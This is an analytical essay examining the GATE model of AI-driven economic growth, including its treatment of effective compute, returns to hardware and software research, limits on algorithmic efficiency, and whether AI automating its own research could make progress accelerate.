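Suppose a developer trains the same Transformer design every year with 4.1 times as much compute as the year before, the historical growth rate that the study cites. Compared with an LSTM, the developer's algorithms seem to improve by about 70% a year on the curves above, or 63% by the study's own calculation. But they don't improve at all compared with the previous year's Transformer, because the design is the same and the whole apparent gain comes from using more compute.

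In GATE, S starts at 1 in 2025, so its growth should measure progress relative to the algorithms of 2025. But the historical estimates behind its initial growth rate measured progress relative to much older algorithms. If some of that measured progress came from growing compute, GATE counts that compute twice, once in Q and again in S.

*GATE* acknowledges that an innovation might cut the compute needed by a factor of two in a small network and a factor of ten in a huge one, and that effective compute can't capture this difference. But the paper calls effective compute a "sufficiently useful abstraction" and notes that AI companies use it for planning. Anthropic, for example, included it in its 2023 safety policy. This is a reasonable defence of using it to compare successive models of similar size and design, since an innovation's savings are unlikely to differ much between them, but a weaker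 defence of using it in a simulation where training runs grow by many orders of magnitude.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses an earlier version of the study's figures to compare efficiency gains with growing and fixed compute. With compute growing as it actually did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain would have come from the Transformer. Forethought thinks the study may understate how much of the gain depends on scale. The study counts mixture-of-experts designs as a constant 2-fold gain, but two other papers put the gain at 7-fold for 10²² FLOP and 20-fold for 10²⁰ FLOP, and both found that it grows with compute.

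The direction of the resulting bias depends on how fast training runs grow. If they stop growing, perhaps because of costs or regulation, a forecast that continues the historical growth of S will probably be too fast. If they grow faster than before, any new algorithm with a steeper slope will help more than past experience would suggest, and the forecast could be too slow. Larger experiments might also make such algorithms easier to find. As Forethought notes, even a poor implementation of a Transformer would now beat an LSTM by a wide margin. Some future algorithms may be useless at present scales, in which case historical growth rates could overstate or understate their effect.

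### Better data and more data

Much of what the literature calls algorithmic progress may come from data, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). As Epoch AI summarises his case, developers have moved from unfiltered web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, and they pay data suppliers large sums. One supplier, Surge AI, had over $1 billion in revenue. Epoch AI finds data a better explanation than scale for the progress of the past year, when training compute hardly grew.

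In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained combinations of model designs and text collections published in each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, the newest data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while the newest design reduced it only 3.7-fold.

Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because the sum of a data effect and a design effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. But effects that add up in test scores don't necessarily multiply in compute. The separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold multiply to 44-fold, but changing data and design together gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The ablation experiments showed the same kind of shortfall.

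In principle, GATE doesn't need to separate gains from algorithms and gains from data, since S can include both. But gains from data may not continue in the same way. Most of the text collections in the experiment are selections from the same archive of web pages, and more careful selection can improve a fixed archive only so far. Selection may also matter less for large models. Patel and Han suggest that a large network has enough capacity to learn from mediocre text without much harm, and that strict filtering would require training it on the same pages dozens of times. Forethought cites a paper which found that, with enough compute, no filtering works best. The experiment can't settle this, since its largest runs were five million times smaller than GATE's initial training run.

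Patel and Han also warn against dismissing better model designs because of their small effect on efficiency. Training becomes unstable or runs out of memory as networks and clusters grow, and much research on model design aims to prevent this. Such an improvement may save little compute in a small experiment, but without it a developer couldn't use ten times as many chips. GATE assumes that developers can always use more chips, so it takes this part of software progress for granted.

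*GATE* says that leaving out data could make its timelines too optimistic, especially for tasks that involve physical work or experiments, where data are expensive to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such bottlenecks would slow the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, but not stop it from accelerating. Both therefore expect data shortages to delay automation, so leaving out data biases GATE towards forecasts that are too fast, although nobody has a good estimate of how much.

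### Cheaper copies and new abilities

GATE also uses the same S for catch-up progress and for progress at the frontier. If a forecaster calculates S from catch-up data, effective training compute rises when developers learn to reproduce existing AI systems with less compute. The model then automates new tasks even though AI has gained no new capabilities, so automation arrives too early.

A new design can sometimes do something the old one couldn't do with any amount of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* notes that the compute saving is undefined if the older algorithm stops improving before it reaches the required performance. No finite value of S can represent such an advance. Studies that measure efficiency at scores both designs can reach leave it out, which would make forecasts too slow.

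*GATE* distinguishes techniques that reduce the compute needed for tasks AI can already do from new architectures, which might open up new tasks without much reducing the compute needed for old ones. The paper considers it infeasible to model the two separately because researchers don't understand how they are related. It concludes that important automation thresholds could arrive earlier or later than the model predicts. The direction of the error depends on which kind of progress dominates, which is not yet known.

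Benchmark results offer some support for using a single index. *Rosetta Stone* (Ho and colleagues) tested whether its capability score could predict a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. The score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data to compare. However, some models departed from the score's predictions in systematic ways. Anthropic's models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while some of Google's did the reverse.

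This is good evidence that abilities tend to rise together across the models built so far. But it doesn't show that one multiplier can represent software, because a capability score reflects compute, data and algorithms together. The *Rosetta Stone* study assumes that algorithmic gains are the same at every scale, since it lacked the data to test this.

### Steps that more chips cannot shorten

Effective compute measures the amount of computing work but doesn't account for the order in which it must be done. Each training step adjusts the network's parameters, and the next step starts from the adjusted network. Thousands of chips can share the work within a step, but the steps must run one after another. Chips also need time to exchange results. If a run needs a million steps and each takes at least one second, it will last at least eleven and a half days, however many chips the developer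 uses.

*GATE* cites a 2024 study by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph which found that delays and data movement could severely limit training runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. If the largest run grew 4.1-fold every year from GATE's initial 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it would reach the lower end of that range in under four years and the upper end in almost nine. Leaving out these limits is harmless at first but could become serious within the period that GATE simulates. Better algorithms might push the limits back by achieving the same result with fewer operations or steps. But ignoring the limits altogether can only bias a forecast towards training runs that grow too fast.

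Counting operations also leaves out some software improvements that work in the other direction. FlashAttention, a method for computing one part of a Transformer while moving less data within the chip, saves time and energy without changing the number of operations. It therefore doesn't raise S if researchers measure S in FLOP, or H if they take H from a chip's peak speed. This makes forecasts slightly too slow, but the effect is limited because a chip that runs at 40% of its peak speed can become at most 2.5 times faster through such methods.

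### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, so a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* argues that reinforcement learning began to work for language models partly because ordinary training on text had made them good enough to succeed sometimes. Forethought adds that small models trained this way stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. Both observations suggest that reinforcement learning's multiplier is close to 1 in small models and much higher in large ones. However, no published work measures how the gain changes with compute, and an experiment would have to separate that gain from the effects of earlier training.

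A single measure of software efficiency, S, doesn't fit the gains from reasoning models very well. Developers used reinforcement learning to produce these models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Suppose a reasoning model performs as well as an ordinary model with ten times its training compute, but generates ten times as much text for each answer. Software efficiency has then risen tenfold for training, but the same hardware produces a tenth as many answers at inference. Raising S to reflect the training gain would make inference look more efficient too.

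*GATE* partly deals with this with a separate factor that lets extra inference compute substitute for some training compute, and it requires more inference compute for the tasks that this makes possible. It treats reinforcement learning from human feedback as one of several phases of continuous training. But the rate at which inference compute substitutes for training compute is a fixed parameter, so GATE can't represent research that improves how models use long reasoning. If such research continues, GATE will underestimate the range of tasks that AI can do. If a user instead adds the gains from reasoning to S, GATE will overestimate how many digital workers the available chips can run. The net effect on output could be positive or negative.

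The arrival of reasoning models was one test of how much accuracy a simple index loses when methods change. Ho and colleagues found that extending the trend in their capability score from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They chose that date to make the test as hard as possible, since every model that raised the frontier afterward was a reasoning model. However, the test covered only one year, and it extended a trend in measured capability, whereas GATE has to predict capability from effective compute.

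## How research spending raises efficiency

GATE uses the 2025 growth rates of hardware and software efficiency as starting values. After that, both rates depend on how much the planner spends on research and how quickly further improvements become harder to find. One equation describes this process, with parameters drawn from studies of chips, chess programs and a few other fields. These parameters imply that software progress will slow sharply unless research budgets grow faster than any economy could sustain for long.

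### The research equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies. *GATE* applies it separately to hardware and software. For software it is

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

where I is annual spending on software research. The hardware version has H in place of S and its own parameters.

The exponent λ controls how much a bigger research budget speeds up progress. If λ were 1, doubling the budget would double the growth rate. When λ is below 1, extra research brings diminishing returns because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results, an effect economists call "stepping on toes". GATE uses 0.14 for both hardware and software, so doubling a budget raises the growth rate by only 10%.

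The exponent φ controls how past progress affects further progress. A positive value means "fishing out", where the easy discoveries come first, while a negative value would mean that each discovery makes the next one easier. GATE sets φ to 0.32 for software and 0.0769 for hardware, so at constant spending, each doubling of S cuts software's growth rate by 20% and each doubling of H cuts hardware's by 5%.

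Researchers can achieve more each year in absolute terms even when φ is positive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives Jones's equation for the absolute yearly gain, which is proportional to S^(1 − φ). With φ at 0.32, a tenfold rise in S makes the yearly gain 4.8 times as large, but the gain would have to be ten times as large to keep the growth rate constant.

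The last parameter, θ, is a constant that scales the result to match current growth.

For the growth rate to stay constant, S^(−φ) × I^λ must stay constant too. If S grows at a rate g_S and spending grows at g_I, S^(−φ) shrinks at a rate of φ × g_S and I^λ grows at λ × g_I. These must cancel, so

g_S = (λ / φ) × g_I

The ratio λ/φ is the returns to research, r. If r is 2 and research input grows by 10% a year, efficiency grows by 20% a year in the long run. If research input stops growing, the growth rate of efficiency gradually falls towards zero. Economists call such models semi-endogenous because research causes the growth but steady growth requires ever more research.

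### Returns to hardware research

For hardware, GATE uses r = 5.2, a figure from Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), which presents an earlier compute-based growth model called the Full Takeoff Model. According to *GATE*, Davidson based the estimate on GPU data from 2006 to 2022 and gave a range of about 4.3 to 7.1.

Davidson divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input, which gives r if both have grown steadily for long enough. GPU price-performance grew by about 28% a year over this period, so r = 5.2 implies that research input grew by only about 5% a year. A small error in that 5% has a large effect on r. If research input had instead grown by 10% a year, r would be 2.8.

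The approach builds on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom and colleagues, 2020), which applied Jones's equation to several fields, including Moore's law. It measured research input as spending divided by researchers' wages, and found that steady progress has needed ever more research. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) re-examined the earlier paper's data on US productivity. It found a similar r, about 0.25 compared with the original 0.32, but couldn't rule out that the measured research input had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13).

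Research and productivity both rose smoothly from 1948 to 2014, with a correlation of 0.974, so almost any other quantity that rose smoothly would explain productivity about as well. The 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for estimating λ and φ separately. Erdil and colleagues say a similar criticism applies to the other fields Bloom and colleagues studied. They also cite Guzey and colleagues (2021), who argued that the results depend on the choice of input measure, especially for Moore's law.

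Dividing growth rates can also give the wrong answer when a field hasn't reached steady growth. With GATE's φ for hardware, a departure from steady growth would take about 33 years to halve, and Davidson's data cover only 16 years. However, companies had been expanding chip research for decades before 2006, so the field may already have been close to steady growth. The data are good evidence that returns to hardware research have been high, but fairly weak evidence for the specific figure of 5.2.

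### Returns to software research

The best data on software research come from computer chess. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers have tested and rated new versions since 2013. They converted rating gains into efficiency gains by treating about 99 rating points as equivalent to a doubling of computing power. They measured research input by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the system developers use to try out proposed changes.

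Fitting a version of Jones's equation with random variation gave λ = 0.39, φ = 0.48 and r = 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 for r. Unlike in the US productivity data, the research input had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.004). When fitted to the first 80% of the data, the equation assigned the remaining 20% about 16 times as much probability as a version without research input did. The researchers still call the evidence weak, partly because causation could run the other way. If developers run more tests when the program seems promising, the fit could overstate or understate how much testing helps.

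Stockfish also shows that dividing growth rates can give a badly wrong estimate of r. The program's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, which gives r = 2.4, almost three times the fitted value of 0.83. At the fitted value, test growth of 23% a year could sustain efficiency growth of only 19%. Stockfish improved much faster than that because it hadn't yet used up its easy gains.

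Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress for each of the other four fields. They used the number of authors publishing on the subject as the research input, and combined the data with deliberately vague prior assumptions about λ and φ.

| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 2013–2024 | 1.3 years | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
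| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (attempts needed to learn a task) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs that test logical formulas) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

Even these ranges assume that the equation and the input measure are right, which a single observation can't test. The doubling time for SAT solvers is inferred from a statement that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware, combined with the usual two-year doubling of Moore's law.

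The fields closest to modern AI grew unusually fast. The computer vision figures imply that the number of authors rose about 1.9-fold a year. Erdil and colleagues note that narrow counts like this one grow fast in new fields because they start from a small base. Author counts also leave out the growing compute available for experiments. If some of the progress came from that compute, the estimates overstate what additional researchers achieve.

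*GATE* summarises these results as returns "on the order of 1.25" without explaining the figure, which lies between the estimates for chess and computer vision, the two examples the paper names. *GATE* then takes λ = 0.4 from chess and calculates φ = 0.4 / 1.25 = 0.32. No field in the study has this combination of values, and using the chess estimates alone would make φ 50% larger.

Newer work points to similar or slightly higher returns. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that Ho and Whitfill found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. GATE's 1.25 is at the low end of this range. Chan and colleagues describe the uncertainty as substantial, so the newer estimates justify trying higher values in GATE but not rejecting 1.25.

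Better estimates would require data that AI companies don't publish. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the biggest unknowns are how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the companies, how much AI models contribute to research, and how companies split research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI models.

### From researchers to dollars

GATE treats the returns above as returns to labour, but the research input in its equation is money. A bigger budget doesn't buy proportionally more research, because part of it goes into higher pay for scarce researchers and additional researchers may be less productive than existing ones. GATE therefore assumes that labour grows with spending to the power 0.35. Under this assumption, doubling the budget increases research labour by only 27%. The exponent on money becomes

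λ = 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14

while φ stays the same, because it depends only on how far efficiency has already come. The returns fall accordingly:

| | λ for labour | λ for money | φ | r for labour | r for money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.4 | 0.14 | 0.0769 | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| Software | 0.4 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 1.25 | 0.44 |

The exponent of 0.35 greatly affects what money can achieve, and *GATE* gives no source for it. An exponent below 1 is reasonable in the short run, when the number of trained researchers is nearly fixed. Over ten or twenty years, high pay attracts more people into the field, so the exponent should be closer to 1. The paper considers values from 0.25 to 1.

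The correction also doesn't fit the chess data. *GATE* describes the 0.4 as an estimate for "human labor inputs on Stockfish", but the study counted automated tests. Tests use computer time, which a project can usually buy more of without driving up the price much. If tests are the right measure of research, λ for money should be close to 0.4.

For hardware, the correction may count the effect of rising pay twice. Davidson describes the Full Takeoff Model as predicting progress from research spending. If the figure of 5.2 relates efficiency directly to spending, it already includes that effect, and the correct φ is 0.14 / 5.2, or 0.027. If Davidson first divided spending by wages, as Bloom and colleagues did, the result is closer to a count of researchers, and GATE's conversion makes more sense.

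A single research budget also doesn't distinguish spending on compute from spending on labour. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily compute can replace research labour. In the baseline model, the two were strong substitutes, so a company short of researchers could run more experiments instead. In an alternative model, where useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, they were strong complements, so more of one achieves little without more of the other.

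If compute and researchers are substitutes, GATE's 0.35 is too pessimistic, because a company can make up for a shortage of researchers by buying compute. If they are complements, the shortage limits research, and useful experiments need more compute as training runs get larger. The study warns that its data on research compute and wages are limited, and four companies are too few to decide between the models.

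*GATE* argues that spending is the simpler measure and will become more suitable as AI takes over research work. That may well be right, but GATE keeps λ at 0.14 throughout a simulation, and that value reflects a world where human researchers are scarce.

### Matching current growth

With the exponents chosen, *GATE* calculates θ by rearranging the research equation and inserting the starting values:

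θ for software = 0.7 × 1^0.32 × (5 × 10⁹)^(−0.14) = 0.0307

θ for hardware = 0.275 × (10¹⁸)^0.0769 × (10¹¹)^(−0.14) = 0.192

The 0.7 and 0.275 are the starting growth rates, and the last number in brackets is annual research spending in dollars. Calculating θ this way makes the model match current growth whatever the exponents are, so the match is not evidence that the exponents are right. Anyone who changes an exponent has to recalculate θ. For example, raising hardware's φ from 0.0769 to 0.1 without changing θ would cut its starting growth rate from 27.5% to about 11%.

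This calculation helps to resolve a contradiction in the paper. The text gives λ for software as 0.14, but the parameter table gives a default of 0.0625 and a range of 0.14 to 1, which excludes the default. With λ = 0.0625 and θ = 0.0307, software would start out growing by 12% a year instead of 70%. The table almost certainly swaps 0.0625 and 0.14, since 0.0625 is the product of the text's low values for λ and for the conversion to money, both 0.25, and so fits the low end of the range.

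The paper also gives two figures for initial annual spending on software research, $10 billion in a heading and $5 billion in the table and the calculation of θ. The $5 billion figure is an assumed 50,000 AI researchers multiplied by $100,000 each. The researcher count is a guess based on the about 20,000 people who wrote machine learning papers in 2019. $5 billion looks very low for a budget meant to cover all software research, because it includes no compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies often use a large part of their compute for experiments.

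The starting budget doesn't affect initial growth, since θ adjusts to it, but it determines how large an increase a given later budget represents. Suppose the planner raises software research to $1.1 trillion a year, about 1% of world output. That is 220 times GATE's starting budget, and it initially raises the growth rate 2.1-fold. If actual spending in 2025 was $50 billion, the same $1.1 trillion would be a 22-fold increase and would raise growth 1.5-fold. Underestimating the current budget therefore inflates GATE's estimate of how much additional spending would raise growth.

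GATE starts with hardware research spending of $100 billion a year. The paper lists 2022 research budgets of $17.5 billion for Intel and between $3 billion and $6 billion each for TSMC, Nvidia, AMD and ASML. It then assumes that about 100 companies do significant hardware research and that their budgets follow Zipf's law, so the second-largest budget is half the largest, the third-largest is a third of it, and so on. This gives about $90 billion, which the paper rounds up. The five listed budgets add up to $37 billion, close to the $40 billion that Zipf's law would give for the top five, but the list omits some large chip companies, such as Samsung and Qualcomm.

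### Growth with constant and rising budgets

If spending stays constant and there is no ceiling, the research equation has an exact solution:

S(t) = (1 + φ × g₀ × t)^(1/φ)

where g₀ is the starting growth rate and t is the number of years. For software after ten years, this is (1 + 0.32 × 0.7 × 10)^(1/0.32) = 3.24^3.125, or about 39. The same formula gives the increase in H relative to its starting value.

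| Years of constant spending | Rise in S | Growth rate of S by then | Rise in S if 70% growth continued | Rise in H | Growth rate of H by then | Rise in H if 27.5% growth continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10-fold | 33% | 33-fold | 3.7-fold | 25% | 4.0-fold |
| 10 | 39-fold | 22% | 1,100-fold | 12-fold | 23% | 16-fold |
| 20 | 204-fold | 13% | 1.2 million-fold | 98-fold | 19% | 245-fold |

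Software improves more than twice as fast as hardware at first, but after about nine years hardware improves faster. This switch happens only because φ is four times as large for software as for hardware. The result is the reverse of the usual view of AI progress, in which algorithms contribute more than chips.

Diminishing returns also make the exact current rate of software progress less important. Suppose S starts out growing 2.7-fold a year, the central estimate of Ho and colleagues for language models, instead of doubling. If both rates continued for ten years, S would end up 20 times as high at the faster rate. But at constant spending, the research equation gives 89-fold growth over the same period instead of 39-fold, so S ends up only 2.3 times as high.

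Because λ is so small, the planner gains much more from spreading research over time than from doing it all at once. Doubling the software budget for ten years raises S 49-fold, while spending the same total over twenty years at the original annual rate raises it 204-fold.

How fast would budgets have to grow to prevent the slowdown? From the condition for steady growth, software spending must grow at a continuous rate of

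g_I = (φ / λ) × g_S = (0.32 / 0.14) × 0.7 = 1.6 a year

which is almost fivefold a year (e^1.6 ≈ 4.95). Starting from $5 billion, the budget would exceed GATE's entire hardware research budget within two years. It would reach $15 trillion after five years and exceed the output of the whole world a little over a year later. Even a research budget that doubles every year would sustain software growth of only 30% a year in the long run.

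Hardware needs far less. To keep H growing by 27.5% a year, spending has to rise by only 16% a year, from $100 billion to about $450 billion after a decade. Companies could plausibly spend that much if the chip industry keeps growing.

The extreme result for software comes mostly from converting to money. The next table shows how the required spending changes with the parameters, starting from 70% growth in each case.

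| Assumptions for software | λ for money | φ | Rise in S after ten years of constant spending | Yearly rise in spending needed to keep 70% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATE's defaults | 0.14 | 0.32 | 39-fold | 5.0-fold |
| Labour grows in proportion to spending | 0.4 | 0.32 | 39-fold | 1.75-fold |
| Chess estimates, with tests at a constant price | 0.39 | 0.48 | 22-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Ho and Whitfill's lower estimate, r = 1.2 for labour | 0.14 | 0.33 | 37-fold | 5.3-fold |
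| Ho and Whitfill's higher estimate, r = 1.9 for labour | 0.14 | 0.21 | 74-fold | 2.9-fold |

The last two rows keep GATE's λ and its conversion to money. At constant spending, software progress slows a lot in every row. The choice of assumptions mainly affects whether more money can prevent the slowdown. A 1.75-fold yearly increase in researchers would be slower than the growth in computer vision authors from 2012 to 2022, so an expanding field might sustain it for a few years. A fivefold yearly increase in spending would become unaffordable almost immediately.

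This is hard to compare with actual software budgets in 2025 and 2026, because companies don't report how much they spend on improving algorithms. But no plausible figure would allow fivefold growth for more than a few years. GATE's parameters therefore imply that software progress will slow markedly unless AI itself changes how research is done.

### The ceiling on software efficiency

GATE also assumes that algorithms can improve only so far, and it slows software with the same function as hardware. Since S starts at 1, the function simplifies to

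growth rate of S = g_S × (1 − log S / log S_max)

where g_S is the growth rate from the research equation and S_max is the highest efficiency that algorithms can reach. The paper's table sets S_max to 10⁴ and its text to 10⁵.

The limit on hardware efficiency can at least be calculated from physics, but no comparable calculation exists for algorithms. *GATE* calls the value of S_max "highly speculative" and offers several rough arguments for it, which give very different answers.

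One estimate of the least compute that could train an image classifier uses a theorem by Bubeck and Sellke. According to the theorem, a network needs n × d parameters to fit its data smoothly, where n is the number of examples and d is the number of dimensions in which the data vary. The estimate uses the 1,000 classes in ImageNet for n and 40 for d, which gives 40,000 parameters. It assumes that the network needs to see 400,000 pieces of data, 400 for each class. At six operations per parameter for each piece, training takes about 10¹¹ FLOP. A leading classifier used 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, so by this estimate efficiency could improve by more than ten orders of magnitude.

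But the theorem's n is the number of training examples, not classes, and ImageNet's standard training set has about 1.3 million images. Using that number in both places raises the minimum to about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and leaves room for only a 25,000-fold improvement. This happens to fall between the paper's two values for S_max, but the argument is still very rough because it concerns one image dataset and an algorithm that reaches the minimum may not exist.

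Another argument, which the paper takes from Davidson, compares AI with people. Ajeya Cotra estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 30 years. Davidson's median estimate for training AI that can do all cognitive tasks is 10³⁶ FLOP, so human learning would be 12 orders of magnitude more efficient. Both numbers are extremely uncertain, and the comparison leaves out evolution's contribution to the brain. It may show that much better algorithms are possible, but it provides little evidence about whether researchers could find them within deep learning, the paradigm that GATE's S_max refers to.

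The paper's remaining argument extrapolates from past progress. Algorithms for images and language improved by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or roughly four orders since 2014. According to the paper, they will more likely than not improve by another four. This is the only argument that leads directly to 10⁴, but if researchers have a better than even chance of reaching 10⁴, the upper limit should be higher.

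Users can set S_max from 50 to 10⁸, and the choice matters most when research spending is growing. The next table compares constant spending with spending that rises enough to keep g_S, the growth rate before the ceiling takes effect, at 70%.

| Maximum S | Rise in S after 10 years, constant spending | Rise in S after 10 years, g_S kept at 70% | Rise in S after 20 years, g_S kept at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
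| No ceiling | 39-fold | 1,100-fold | 1.2 million-fold |
| 10⁵ (text) | 26-fold | 190-fold | 3,300-fold |
| 10⁴ (table) | 24-fold | 135-fold | 1,300-fold |

At constant spending, the contradiction between the paper's text and table hardly matters, because diminishing returns keep S well below either ceiling. When research accelerates, the ceiling becomes one of the main limits on progress. Both of GATE's values for the ceiling then keep S far below what the research equation alone would predict, even though two of the paper's three arguments, as it presents them, suggest that algorithms could improve by at least ten orders of magnitude.

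## What changes when AI does the research

A company that wants more researchers has to hire people, who are scarce and expensive. If AI systems could do the same work, the company could run copies of them on its free chips, and each improvement in software would let those chips run more copies. Better software would then lead to more research on software, even without new chips or a bigger budget.

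### The threshold for acceleration

Suppose AI can do everything that human AI researchers do. A fixed stock of chips performs K FLOP a year for research, and running one AI researcher takes c effective FLOP a year. The number of AI researchers is then

L = S × K / c

K and c are constant, so research labour grows in proportion to S. With L as the input, the research equation becomes

growth rate of S = constant × S^(−φ) × S^λ = constant × S^(λ − φ)

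If the returns to research labour, r = λ/φ, exceed 1, each gain in S speeds up the next one. If r is below 1, progress still slows down, though less than it would with a constant number of researchers.

GATE's values for labour are λ = 0.4 and φ = 0.32, so r is 1.25 and the exponent is 0.08. A tenfold gain in S multiplies its growth rate by 10^0.08, an increase of about 20%. The acceleration is slow at first. If growth started at 70% a year, S would rise 61-fold in five years, compared with 33-fold if growth stayed at 70%. Under this formula S would become infinite after about 18 years, so some factor the formula omits would have to limit growth before then.

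A ceiling on software efficiency (S) could outweigh the faster growth from extra researchers. With a ceiling of 10⁴, GATE's ceiling function cuts the growth rate by a quarter after a tenfold gain in S. Together with the 20% gain from extra researchers, this lowers the growth rate by about 10%. Growth speeds up from the starting point only if λ − φ exceeds 1 / ln S_max. With λ at 0.4, r must be above about 1.4 for a ceiling of 10⁴, or 1.28 for a ceiling of 10⁵.

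| Assumptions for research labour | r | Growth rate after a tenfold gain in S, no ceiling | The same, ceiling of 10⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant number of researchers, φ = 0.32 | 1.25 | −52% | −64% |
| AI researchers, chess estimates | 0.83 | −19% | −39% |
| AI researchers, Ho and Whitfill's lower estimate | 1.2 | +17% | −13% |
| AI researchers, GATE's values | 1.25 | +20% | −10% |
| AI researchers, Ho and Whitfill's higher estimate | 1.9 | +55% | +16% |

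λ is fixed at 0.4 in Ho and Whitfill's rows. The estimates of r fall on both sides of the threshold of 1, and even the most precise, for chess, is only about one standard error below it.

Automation can also cause a one-time jump in the growth rate, whatever the value of r. If AI made research labour ten times as plentiful overnight, software would progress about 2.5 times as fast (10^0.4). If r is below 1, this speedup would fade, but it could still produce several years' worth of progress first.

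All this assumes that AI has taken over every research task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the period before that, when better technology both increases the research that AI can do per unit of compute and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. Because the tasks in this model are complements, the remaining human tasks limit total research output. In the extreme case where research needs every task in fixed proportions, AI that did 90% of them could raise output at most tenfold, by freeing all the human researchers to work on the other 10%.

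### Why the loop is missing from GATE

In *GATE*, digital workers produce ordinary output but do no research. The planner divides effective compute between training AI and running it on economic tasks, and the only input to research is money. Better software therefore speeds up software research only indirectly, by automating more tasks, which raises world output and funds a larger research budget.

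This feedback is very weak because λ for money is only 0.14. After a tenfold gain in S, research spending would have to rise about 190-fold (10^(0.32/0.14)) to keep S growing at the same rate. With AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips, research labour would have to rise only 6.3-fold, and the tenfold gain in S would already raise it by more than that.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), who both worked on GATE, say in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the model excludes a "software intelligence explosion", by which they mean software efficiency rising by several orders of magnitude within a year. GATE technically allows this, but only if the whole economy grows at "absurdly high rates", such as over 1,000% a year, whereas in the popular version of the idea, AI improves rapidly without much economic growth.

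Under the research equation, research spending would have to rise from $5 billion to about $25 trillion a year for software efficiency to grow tenfold a year from the start, even without a ceiling. Hundredfold growth would take about $3,500 trillion, or some 30 times world output.

Potlogea and Ho report that some AI researchers find GATE "far too conservative" for this reason. The objection seems right if AI takes over research. As S and H rise, an AI researcher costs less to run, so a constant budget buys more research. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by subtracting the growth in the prices of research inputs from the growth in spending. GATE has no such correction. Raising λ for money to 1, the top of GATE's range, wouldn't fix this, because growth in S would slow exactly as before if spending stayed constant. Davidson's earlier Full Takeoff Model does let AI automate software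 research, so compute-based models need not leave this effect out.

### Experiments need chips too

Researchers usually have to test their ideas by training networks, and a fixed stock of chips limits how many tests they can run. If research requires those tests, adding more AI researchers will eventually achieve very little.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu replace labour in the research equation with a measure of research effort, F, that combines researchers L with compute for experiments E:

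F = (γ × E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other: if compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. Suppose the weights are equal, and AI multiplies the number of researchers by 100 while compute for experiments stays the same. Research effort rises 30-fold if σ is 2. If σ is 0.5, it only doubles, and no further increase in researchers will take it beyond that.

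The threshold for acceleration therefore depends on σ:

| σ | Condition for accelerating progress | With λ = 0.4 and φ = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 (substitutes) | λ > φ | Met |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ) × λ > φ | Met only if researchers' weight, 1 − γ, is above 80% |
| Below 1 (complements) | φ < 0 | Not met |

In the last case, progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find, and it would then accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible. The middle case also looks unpromising. When σ is 1, researchers' weight equals their share of spending, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model.

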